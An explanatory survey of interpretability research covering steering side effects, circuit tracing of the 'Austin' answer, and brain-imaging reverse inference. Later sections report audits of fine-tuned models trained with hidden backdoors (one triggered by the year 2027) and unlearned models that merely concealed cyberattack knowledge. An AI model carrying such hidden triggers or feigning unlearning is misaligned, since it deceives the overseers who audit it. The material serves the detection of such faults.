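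Using an average Jacobian, as the J-lens does, avoids computing one for every prompt. Whether the average is good enough depends on how much a vector's effects vary between contexts.

### How far one feature's effects agree

Hoang and colleagues measured this variation for SAE features halfway through Gemma-2-2B. They took many contexts in which a feature was active, removed the feature, and recorded how the logits changed. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction, scaled by the feature's activation. If the later layers responded the same way each time, the logit changes would all point in the same direction.

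They expected the answer to depend on what the feature does, and used an analogy from programming. A value-like feature represents fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever is in the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier.

To find value-like features, they used a search for the features that control which country the model assigns to a city. For pointer-like features, they gave the model four tasks that it had to learn from the prompt:

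- copying the word that followed a random sequence;
- matching trigger words to arbitrary labels;
- completing rules about made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin";
- translating words after a few examples, which also draws on vocabulary the model already knows.

They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently active across different prompts. They did all this with three types of SAE, which differ in how they limit the number of active features.

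Hardly any value-like feature had a single consistent effect:

| Type of SAE | Value-like features with enough data | One shared direction | Some low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

A low-dimensional pattern means the effects vary mostly along a few directions. For example, removing a feature for France might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and those of other languages in another.

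The pointer-like features had more erratic effects. Across the four tasks and three SAEs, the selection produced 239 features, counting a feature once for each task in which it appeared. Three had effects that shared one direction, three had effects within a few directions, and the other 233 had effects too scattered to fit any of the patterns.

Removing nine of these features together cut the model's accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the features' effects vary because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. A feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time.

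It may still be possible to forecast the effects of steering such a feature, but not as a fixed list of words. Someone who knew that the feature supports copying could guess that removing it will lower the logit of whichever word the model was about to copy. They would need to read the prompt as well as the activation to make that forecast.

The study covers one layer of one small model, and its labels depend on cut-offs that Hoang and colleagues chose and don't regard as universal. A feature whose effects agree fairly well could miss the cut-off for "one shared direction" and still be useful for steering. Hoang and colleagues also removed features instead of amplifying them, and the effects of one may not predict the effects of the other.

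### Choosing features that steer cleanly

Duan measured agreement on a scale and tried to forecast it using only facts about each feature available before steering. He wanted to identify features that would have consistent effects and disturb little else.

He studied 300 SAE features in each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. He added each feature's direction to the stream at the last token of short passages from Wikipedia. Some of the passages activated the feature strongly, some were random, and some barely activated it or didn't activate it at all. For each feature he computed two scores:

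- **Stability** is the average cosine similarity between the logit change in one passage and the feature's mean logit change over all its passages. A feature with the same effect everywhere scores 1.
- **Collateral spread** is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than a small threshold. In some tests, he divided this by the size of the logit change, so that a feature didn't look clean just because it was weak.

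He then compared seven sets of predictors. Five each used one kind of information: how often the feature fires, how strongly it fires, the geometry of its direction, which other features fire alongside it, and the direct effect of its direction on the logits, skipping the later layers. The sixth combined all of these except firing strength, and the seventh combined all five. For each set, he fitted a linear model on four-fifths of the features and tested it on the rest.

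The table shows results for the sixth set. The scores are rank correlations, which are 1 if the forecast puts the features in the right order and 0 if it does no better than chance. The last two columns show the gain over forecasts from frequency or strength alone, averaged over eight measures of side effects.

| Model | Stability | Collateral spread | Gain over frequency | Gain over strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
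| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

In all four models, then, how strongly a feature fires was a worse guide to its side effects than the other information combined.

The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 Small it was crowding, which measures how close a feature's direction lies to those of other features. Crowded features disturbed more of the later features, as expected from the straight-line formula. In Llama, the size of the direct push on the logits best predicted collateral spread, and in Gemma, the length of the feature's input weights best predicted stability. A rule of thumb from one model may therefore fail in another, although Duan's general procedure worked to some extent in all of them.

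Duan tested whether the forecasts could pick out good features in practice. He ranked features he had kept out of the fitting, took groups of 25 to 32 from the top and bottom of the ranking, and steered with them on new passages.

| Model | Stability, top group | Stability, bottom group | Collateral per unit of effect, top group | Collateral per unit of effect, bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
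| GPT-2 Small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Only in GPT-2 Small was the top group significantly better on both scores, and the evidence on collateral there was weaker. In Pythia the gain was in stability, and in Llama it was in collateral. Gemma's top group had slightly less collateral but no advantage in stability. (These stability figures ignore sign, so a feature that pushes some passages in exactly the opposite direction still counts as stable.)

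Stability differs much more between models than between groups. Even the features that Duan's method picked as clean in Llama had a stability of only 0.22, so a feature's effect in one passage is little help in predicting its effect in another. Stability was much lower in Gemma and Llama, where 13 and 15 layers follow the steered one, than in Pythia and GPT-2 Small, where one and four do. This is consistent with later layers making effects depend on context, but the models also differ in size and type of SAE, so four models are too few to establish the cause.

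Duan tested whether the results held under different set-ups. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage in stability remained when he halved or doubled the steering strength, but the advantage in collateral faded at double strength. In Llama, when he used a dictionary with four times as many features, the forecasts still beat the simple baselines, but choosing features by forecast became less reliable. The remaining benefit was in stability instead of collateral.

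Duan fitted the method to the measured side effects of other features in the same model, so using it on a new model would require steering with a few hundred features first. The method forecasts whether a feature's effects will be consistent on average, but not what they will be.

### How much a behaviour will change, and which way

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast these effects in terms a user would recognise. They listed 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and refusal, and asked how steering towards each one changes the others.

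Ong and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 67 behaviours, they built a vector from the difference between prompts that express the behaviour and prompts that suppress it. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of these vectors reliably changed their intended behaviour. They applied them at five strengths on 96 prompts, avoiding strengths that made the text incoherent. Another language model then scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

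Each steering vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine. About 64% of the variation in each model followed one pattern, in which some vectors made responses longer, with more explanation and initiative, and others made them terser.

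Cosine similarity between the directions of different behaviours explained at most 19% of the variation in steering's side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. People often use this comparison to check a vector for side effects, on the assumption that similar directions do similar things. But cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while many of the effects were not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had opposite signs in this way, so a prediction from cosine similarity must get one of the two effects wrong.

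A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusal, so a vector with low similarity isn't necessarily safe.

Ong and colleagues instead used two separate vectors for each behaviour, one for causing it and one for recognising it. Their forecast for the effect of steering towards behaviour i on behaviour j is

forecast = (W v_i) · r_j.

Here v_i is the steering vector for i, and r_j is a linear probe that detects j from the model's internal state a few layers later. The matrix W maps a change at the steered layer to the resulting change at the probe's layer. Ong and colleagues fitted W and the probes to ordinary responses, without steering.

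This can make the effects lopsided. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their probes are (1, −1) and (1, 0). Steering towards A changes B's probe reading by 1, but steering towards B changes A's by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Each vector still raises the reading for its own behaviour, A's by 1 and B's by 0.6. The cosine similarity between the steering vectors is 0.6, which would lead one to expect a positive effect in both directions.

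The matrix W takes the place of the Jacobian across four or five layers. Unlike the Jacobian, W is the same for every prompt, so it can't account for context. It also comes from a regression on ordinary text, so it captures which later states tend to accompany which earlier ones, but changing an earlier state may not produce the later state that normally accompanies it.

To test the forecasts, Ong and colleagues held out one steering vector at a time and predicted how its effects on the other behaviours would rank. They included only the behaviours that their probes could recognise reliably, 37 to 46 of the 67. The scores are again rank correlations.

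| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between written definitions of the behaviours | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probes without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probes with W | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector already measured | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
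| Agreement between two halves of the measurements | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The full method was more accurate than every other forecast that doesn't require steering, but its predictions matched the measured effects much less closely than repeated measurements matched each other. Copying the effects of a similar vector was more accurate than the full method, but it requires having already measured many vectors in the same model.

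The size of a change depended mostly on the behaviour, and some behaviours change easily under almost any vector. Ranking behaviours by the average change that other vectors had caused identified the largest changes better than the full method did. The direction of a change depended on the particular pair of vector and behaviour, and the full method was more useful for predicting it. The method got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time for the tenth of effects it forecast to be largest, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

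Ong and colleagues also replaced the forecast W v_i with the shift that steering actually produced at the later layer. This hardly helped, and in two of the three models it slightly lowered the score. Most of the error therefore came from the probes rather than the linear map between layers. The probes detect a behaviour in ordinary text but do not always predict how much steering will change it. The effects also grew roughly linearly with steering strength over the range tested. Averaged over many prompts and at moderate strengths, steering seems more predictable than one would expect from Hewitt's vectors.

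For a single steering vector, measuring the side effects directly takes about as many responses as forecasting them, and is much more accurate. Measuring one vector took 1,920 responses (20 to each of 96 prompts), while the forecasts needed 1,288 to 2,039 per model. Forecasts are more useful when there are many candidate vectors, since measuring all of them took about 128,000 responses per model. They can also help auditors decide which behaviours to look at first.

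All these results also depend on the model that scored the responses. Scores from a second model, from a different family, closely matched the first model's, but human raters reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of the 15 behaviours they checked.

### Is prediction the right standard?

In autumn 2026, posts about Goodfire's work on neurons reopened an argument about what interpretability is for. On 10 November, Tigges and colleagues described neurons as "predictable", meaning that a written description predicts when a neuron will fire. Four days later, testingthewaters argued that a theory must do more than explain what everyone already knows, and that its value lies in its "counterfactual predictive power in novel situations".

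testingthewaters bases this demand on the field's own stated purpose. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that developers keep discovering capabilities in their models, some of them harmful, years after training. They hoped that reverse-engineering might explain such problems and perhaps even anticipate those of models that nobody had built yet. If that is the goal, success on familiar text is weak evidence, because the problems that worry people most come up in unfamiliar situations.

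In an essay from October, Cammarata says he wants researchers to examine a network's neurons and circuits directly, watch data flow through them, and use AI agents to run large numbers of experiments that test explanations. This programme could succeed in explaining how a network works even if nobody could predict the network's response to a strange new prompt.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by results, as Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). A method can meet that standard without predicting what a model will do. If a model gives a wrong answer, an engineer can trace it to a component, change the component and run the prompt again, even if no one predicted the error.

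Explanations still have to be tested, because plausible ones are easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Some of the salmon's brain regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis made so many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

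In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as the search for causal and falsifiable explanations. A falsifiable explanation has to rule out some experimental result, so it makes a prediction. Huang and Liu made such predictions about their neuron before they ran their tests. Both sides therefore need predictions, but they disagree about whether it is enough to predict the result of a chosen experiment on a familiar kind of prompt, or whether an explanation should also hold for kinds of prompt that nobody has tried.

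Sceptics doubt that interpretability can do the latter. Some complain that researchers tend to explain a phenomenon after someone else has discovered it, as with grokking, where a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Others argue that running a complex system is usually the most efficient way to predict it. This is a serious objection to forecasting one output from one prompt, since even the straight-line method has to run the model first. The objection is weaker when nobody knows which prompt to try. An explanation that identified a rare trigger for harmful behaviour would be valuable even if confirming it took an ordinary run of the model.

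An engineer doesn't need to predict the side effects of steering to repair a known fault, but does need to predict them to claim that a model will behave safely on new inputs.

The steering forecasts partly meet testingthewaters' stricter standard, which is that explanations should beat a plain reading of the prompt. Ong and colleagues' forecasts easily beat a similar baseline, the written definitions of the behaviours. But Ong and colleagues tested new vectors on the same six sets of prompts, and Duan's new passages came from the same encyclopedia as the old ones.

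Hoang and colleagues came closest to testing a model in an unfamiliar situation. Their made-up rules and random sequences resemble one of the tests that testingthewaters proposes. The model had to learn the pattern from the prompt itself, and almost none of the features that supported this had an effect that a fixed direction could describe.

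## Tracing the answer "Austin" back to the neurons behind it

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The output is the same either way, so finding out which happened requires examining the model's internal values.

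*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence of both routes in the same run. The paper uses circuit tracing, which starts from the logit of a known answer and works backwards to the units that raised or lowered it. The later layers have already run by then, so the researcher can look up how they responded instead of predicting it.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

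A logit is a sum of everything the layers wrote, divided by the scale of the final normalisation, so the model's last step is easy to undo. Going further back is harder, because a late neuron's activation is not a simple sum of what earlier neurons wrote. Circuit tracing deals with this by treating some of the recorded values as constants. In the version that Arora and colleagues apply to Llama models, three kinds of value stay as they were in the run:

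- the scale by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream;
- the weight that each attention head gives to each earlier token;
- the fraction 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) by which Swish multiplies a neuron's gate sum z.

Nearly everything else is addition and multiplication by constants. A neuron's contribution to the logit is then

contribution = activation × gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the logit would change with that activation if the constants stayed the same. One backward pass through the network, the procedure that developers use in training, gives the gradients for all the neurons.

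The exception is the multiplication inside each SwiGLU neuron. For example, a neuron with a gate sum of 3 and a linear sum of 2 has an activation of about 5.7. Both sums come from the same residual stream, so if every input grew by 1%, the activation would grow by about 2%. The contributions assigned to the inputs would then total 11.4, twice the real activation. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at this point, which brings the total back to 5.7. Otherwise, a contribution would double each time its path went through an MLP.

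The earlier example with two neurons shows how this works. The logit of Y was 0.8 + s − 2 × ReLU(c + s − 1.0), where s is the first neuron's addition of 0.5. If the record shows c at 1.0, the ReLU's input was positive and passed through unchanged. For this run, the formula is therefore a plain sum:

0.8 + s − 2c − 2s + 2.0 = 0.8 + 0.5 − 2.0 − 1.0 + 2.0 = 0.3.

The terms containing s match the effects found earlier, which were +0.5 directly and −1.0 through the second neuron, or −0.5 in total. If c had been 0, the ReLU would have blocked its input, and the last three terms would have been missing.

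The sum is exact for the recorded run, but it doesn't always show the effect of removing a neuron. When c is 0.8, the logit of Y is 0.7 and the first neuron's total contribution is again −0.5. But removing that neuron would raise the logit by only 0.1, to 0.8, because the second neuron would switch off partway through the removal. Researchers therefore treat a trace as a hypothesis and test it by changing the units it identifies.

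Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient over several values of the neuron between off and on. In this example, the gradient is +1 for the first 0.2 of the neuron's addition and −1 for the remaining 0.3, which gives the correct effect of −0.1. But it needs several backward passes, and other researchers have found it noisy in deep models.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues considered neurons too polysemantic to trace. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a set of 30 million substitute units, called features, that imitates the model's MLP layers. Features are often easier to label than neurons. The substitute never matches the model exactly, so on each prompt they added back the difference as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They took the attention weights from the original model's run on that prompt.

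They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contributed to one another and to the answer. They removed the parts that contributed little and grouped the remaining features by hand. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas raise features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" raise a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. This group and the Texas features together raise features that promote "Austin".

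The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. They had chosen the groups and labels beforehand, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. First they inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values:

- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals. The model named other state capitals.
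- Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the group that promotes capitals, along with the Austin features, but left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching path through California to Sacramento. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the steps the model was already carrying out.

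Extreme activation values can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the proposed path, as can ablation. But general disruption is unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers swapped in, so the swap is stronger evidence than the inhibition tests.

Part of the agreement between the graph and the tests is automatic. The editing method holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. After that layer, effects can differ from those the graph predicts, and some indirect steps in the graph may not exist in the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers.

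"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### The same method with the model's own neurons

Arora and colleagues traced Llama-3.1-8B through its own neurons, without training a substitute. They think neurons had compared badly with SAE features partly because earlier studies measured the coordinates of an MLP's output, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring the neurons' activations instead made the circuits, the sets of units needed to explain a behaviour, about 100 times smaller.

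The main test was subject-verb agreement. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should favour "have" over "has", even though the nearest noun could mislead it in similar sentences. Arora and colleagues chose the highest-scoring neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four patterns, then tested them on 40 new pairs. They kept the chosen neurons as they were and set the others to their averages. Faithfulness is the share of the original margin that survives:

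faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit − margin with nothing) / (full margin − margin with nothing).

"Nothing" here means every unit is at its average. Suppose the full margin is 5, the margin with nothing is 1 and the circuit alone gives 4.6. Its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9.

A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces the circuit's activations with their averages and leaves the rest of the model intact. The best score is 0, which means that the rest of the model can't produce the right verb without the circuit. A circuit can be perfectly faithful even if the backup components described earlier could take over from it, but its completeness score would then be well above 0.

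With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect. Arora and colleagues say a circuit of around 100 is enough to control the model's behaviour on this task. They count a neuron separately at each token, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 neurons in total.

When neurons and SAE features were scored with integrated gradients, a circuit of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than one of SAE features to do equally well. RelP, the method with fixed values, closed the gap and took one backward pass instead of ten. It also slightly improved the results for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not for those trained on the residual stream.

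Neurons also represent a layer exactly, an advantage that these scores don't reflect. An SAE only approximates the layer, and Arora and colleagues counted the leftover error as part of a circuit when it scored highly enough. Some of an SAE circuit's faithfulness can therefore come from error that nobody can interpret.

The researchers also tested RelP on a public benchmark of five tasks, where the units are whole attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. RelP's average gap was 0.08, versus 0.74 for a random choice. A simpler gradient method also scored 0.08, so RelP's advantage is clearer for neurons than for large components.

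Listing the important neurons is also much easier than describing how they interact. When Arora and colleagues traced connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, with a choice between two verb forms in templated sentences.

### Twenty-three neurons behind "Austin"

They then turned to the Dallas question, using the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They traced back from the sum of the five highest logits and kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of it. These shares can add up to more than 100%, because an early neuron and a later one that it activates are both credited with the same contribution. From the 257, they hand-picked 23 neurons whose automated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues.

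| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples of what the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | |
| Promotes a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | "capital", in all four |
| Promotes "Austin" | 3 | 30 and 31 | words ending in "un" |

The path is less likely to be a product of the transcoder because similar steps appear in a different model with different units. But Arora and colleagues were looking for those steps when they chose the 23 neurons, and the other 234 also contributed to the answer.

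The neurons' descriptions would not have been much help in predicting the answer. Someone who saw the neuron for words ending in "un" fire would probably not have predicted "Austin", and one of the two neurons in the Dallas group fires mainly for Houston. The researchers could identify the neurons' roles only because they knew the answer and could calculate what each neuron had contributed to it. Thirteen of the 23 neurons contributed through a negative activation, like the "John" neuron in the same model.

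Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "State" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. They reported one multiplier for each group, so the test shows only that some multiplier has the expected effect.

They also tested one neuron from the group that promotes capitals, number 8079 in layer 23, on 50 similar questions. Its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By scaling its activation between zero and twice its original value, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. What they learned from tracing can therefore apply to similar prompts, though it failed on some of them here.

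### From one answer to a hidden habit

A trace explains an answer that someone has already seen. Developers also want to find habits that a model picked up during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) but hasn't yet shown. To help find them, developers can record the same internal values in the original and fine-tuned models and compare them.

Researchers at OpenAI had already made such comparisons with SAE features. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a procedure for studying models that became misaligned after problematic fine-tuning. The procedure first selects the features whose activations differ most between the two versions of the model.

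In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons directly, without a dictionary of features. They found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in the original training. Descriptions of neurons in the original model are therefore still useful after fine-tuning, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. They applied this method to models, most of which other researchers had trained to have known faults, including backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present.

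新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, also describes a test of whether the comparison helps an auditor who doesn't know what a model was trained to do. The test used 68 adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. Ten were clean, and 58 had hidden behaviours such as treating false facts as true or exploiting flaws in a reward. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it, even when someone guessed correctly.

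The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

| Tools | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the largest change made by fine-tuning | 61% |
| The same, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Steering accounts for 21 percentage points of the improvement and the neurons for 14. The percentages cover only models that had something to find, so they don't measure how often the auditor raised false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, and might have been lenient towards its own style of reasoning. It judged them using a description of each model's training, which nobody would have in a real audit.

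One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. An auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts. This comes close to prediction, since the auditor described something the model had not yet done. But besides reading activations, the auditor could compare the neurons with those of the original model and steer the model to see what changed.

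Shone and Dunlap chose neurons that should fire on harmful text and used their activations to flag it. The activations generally worked better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can learn how much weight to give each part of the internal state, while a neuron has only the weights it got when the model was trained. Neurons did better at steering, where their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

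### Answers that unlearning had hidden

The same comparison can show whether a model has lost a piece of knowledge or only stopped expressing it. Developers sometimes use a form of fine-tuning called unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. They usually check the result with multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 questions about cybersecurity. Some unlearned models scored close to 25% on it, about what they would get by guessing among four options.

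Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, without the letters. According to 新智元, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some of the suppressed answers to first place. This works like patching, except that the replacement values come from an earlier version of the model instead of another prompt.

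新智元 describes two ways the knowledge was hidden. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption in the later computation. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, this disruption lay largely along one direction in the model's internal state. Removing that direction made the correct answer rank first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

With four other methods, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers and lose its lead near the end. These methods increased the activations of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, usually by 3 to 50 times. A description of what makes these neurons fire would include almost nothing about cybersecurity. The researchers could see the neurons' role only by comparing them with the same neurons before unlearning.

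### An explanation of one run

A trace is exact because it fixes the attention weights, gates and normalisation scales at their values from one run. These values change on another prompt, as do the error nodes in an attribution graph, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call their substitute model "local" to a prompt.

Because the attention weights are fixed, a trace can show that a head carried information about Dallas to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

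Researchers have to test how far each finding carries over to other prompts. The agreement circuits worked on new sentences with the same structure, and neuron 8079 worked on most questions about capitals. The results for poems are less encouraging, because Lindsey and colleagues found words planned in advance in only about half of the poems they studied. In one poem by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, and adding one for "green", changed the probability of the last word. The same edit at other tokens had no effect.

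A trace can also miss much of what supports an answer. According to 新智元, for each of 15 of the 18 facts in the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model get the fact wrong. A path through 23 neurons is a selection from a larger set, and a different selection might fit the record equally well. The problem probably grows with model size, since inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons for each token.

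Reading the results also takes time. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort to understand, even for prompts of only tens of words. Arora and colleagues have since automated much of the work of grouping and describing neurons. But models now often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and each word has its own trace.

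## What brain imaging teaches about reasoning back from an activation

Neuroscientists were inferring the causes of brain activity long before anyone traced a language model. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanner measures activity across a person's brain while they perform a task. If a region becomes active when people process language, researchers conclude that language engages it. Many then reason in the other direction, concluding that a new task must have involved language because the same region was active.

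Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for reasoning back from brain activity to a mental process. Poldrack's 2006 paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* described an epidemic of it. One study he cites compared brain activity in rats while they suckled pups and after they received cocaine. The striatum, a region associated with reward, was more active during suckling, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine. Even if reward always activates the striatum, that conclusion follows only if nothing else does.

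### Broca's area and language

Poldrack argued that a reverse inference can still provide some evidence that a mental process is present. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how selectively the region responds, meaning how much more often it is active when the process is present than when it is absent. The conclusion also depends on how likely the process was in the first place.

He tested the common assumption that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, indicates language. He used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, to count how often experiments had found activity in a 20-millimetre cube there.

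| | Language tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, which means the activation multiplies the odds that language was involved by 2.3. If the probability was 50% beforehand, it rises to 69%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

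Even odds may be too high. Only 27% of all comparisons in the database involved language, as did only 45% of those in which Broca's area was active. Broca's area also takes part in processing actions and music and in working memory, according to *Fronto-thalamic networks and the left ventral thalamic nuclei play a key role*, a study of language loss after strokes.

Smaller regions were more selective. A 4-millimetre cube at the same spot had a Bayes factor of 4.5, and a 40-millimetre cube had one of 1.7. But a single artificial neuron, though small, can still be a poor guide if it is polysemantic.

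Poldrack also suggested that sets of regions might be more selective than single ones. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* takes a related approach, comparing activity across many studies to work out which mental process that activity indicates.

### The same calculation for a neuron

Suppose a neuron fires in 90% of passages on some topic and 5% of all others. Its Bayes factor is 90 / 5 = 18, which the same convention would class as strong evidence. Now suppose 1% of passages concern the topic. Out of 10,000 passages, the neuron fires in 90 of the 100 on the topic and in 495 of the other 9,900. When it fires, the probability that the topic is present is therefore

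90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

The neuron is far more selective than Broca's area, yet most of its firings are false alarms because the topic is rare. But if the model's answer already makes the topic 50% likely, a firing raises the probability to about 95%.

| Probability before the activation | After activity in Broca's area (factor 2.3) | After the neuron fires (factor 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 15% |
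| 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 69% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

This can also lead analysts to see what they expected. Someone who was 90% sure before looking at Broca's area will be 95% sure afterwards, and may think the scan gave them confidence they mostly already had. If the 90% was a bad guess, the scan will barely correct it.

The neuron's 95% also assumes that the relevant comparison is its 5% firing rate across all other passages. Once the output is known, only passages that could have led to that output matter. Suppose the topic is the city of Paris and the output contains the word "Paris". The alternatives now include passages about the Trojan prince Paris, and a neuron that responds partly to the name might fire in 60% of them. If the odds were even beforehand, the neuron's firing would then raise the probability that the topic is the city only to 60%.

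Searching through many neurons makes this problem worse. If each of the roughly 460,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fired on 5% of unrelated passages, about 23,000 would fire on any given passage for reasons unrelated to the answer. An analyst who knew the answer could probably find a few whose descriptions seemed to explain it.

### A dead salmon in a scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran such a search in the dead-salmon experiment mentioned earlier. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they looked for places in the fish where the signal was stronger while the photographs were shown than during rest.

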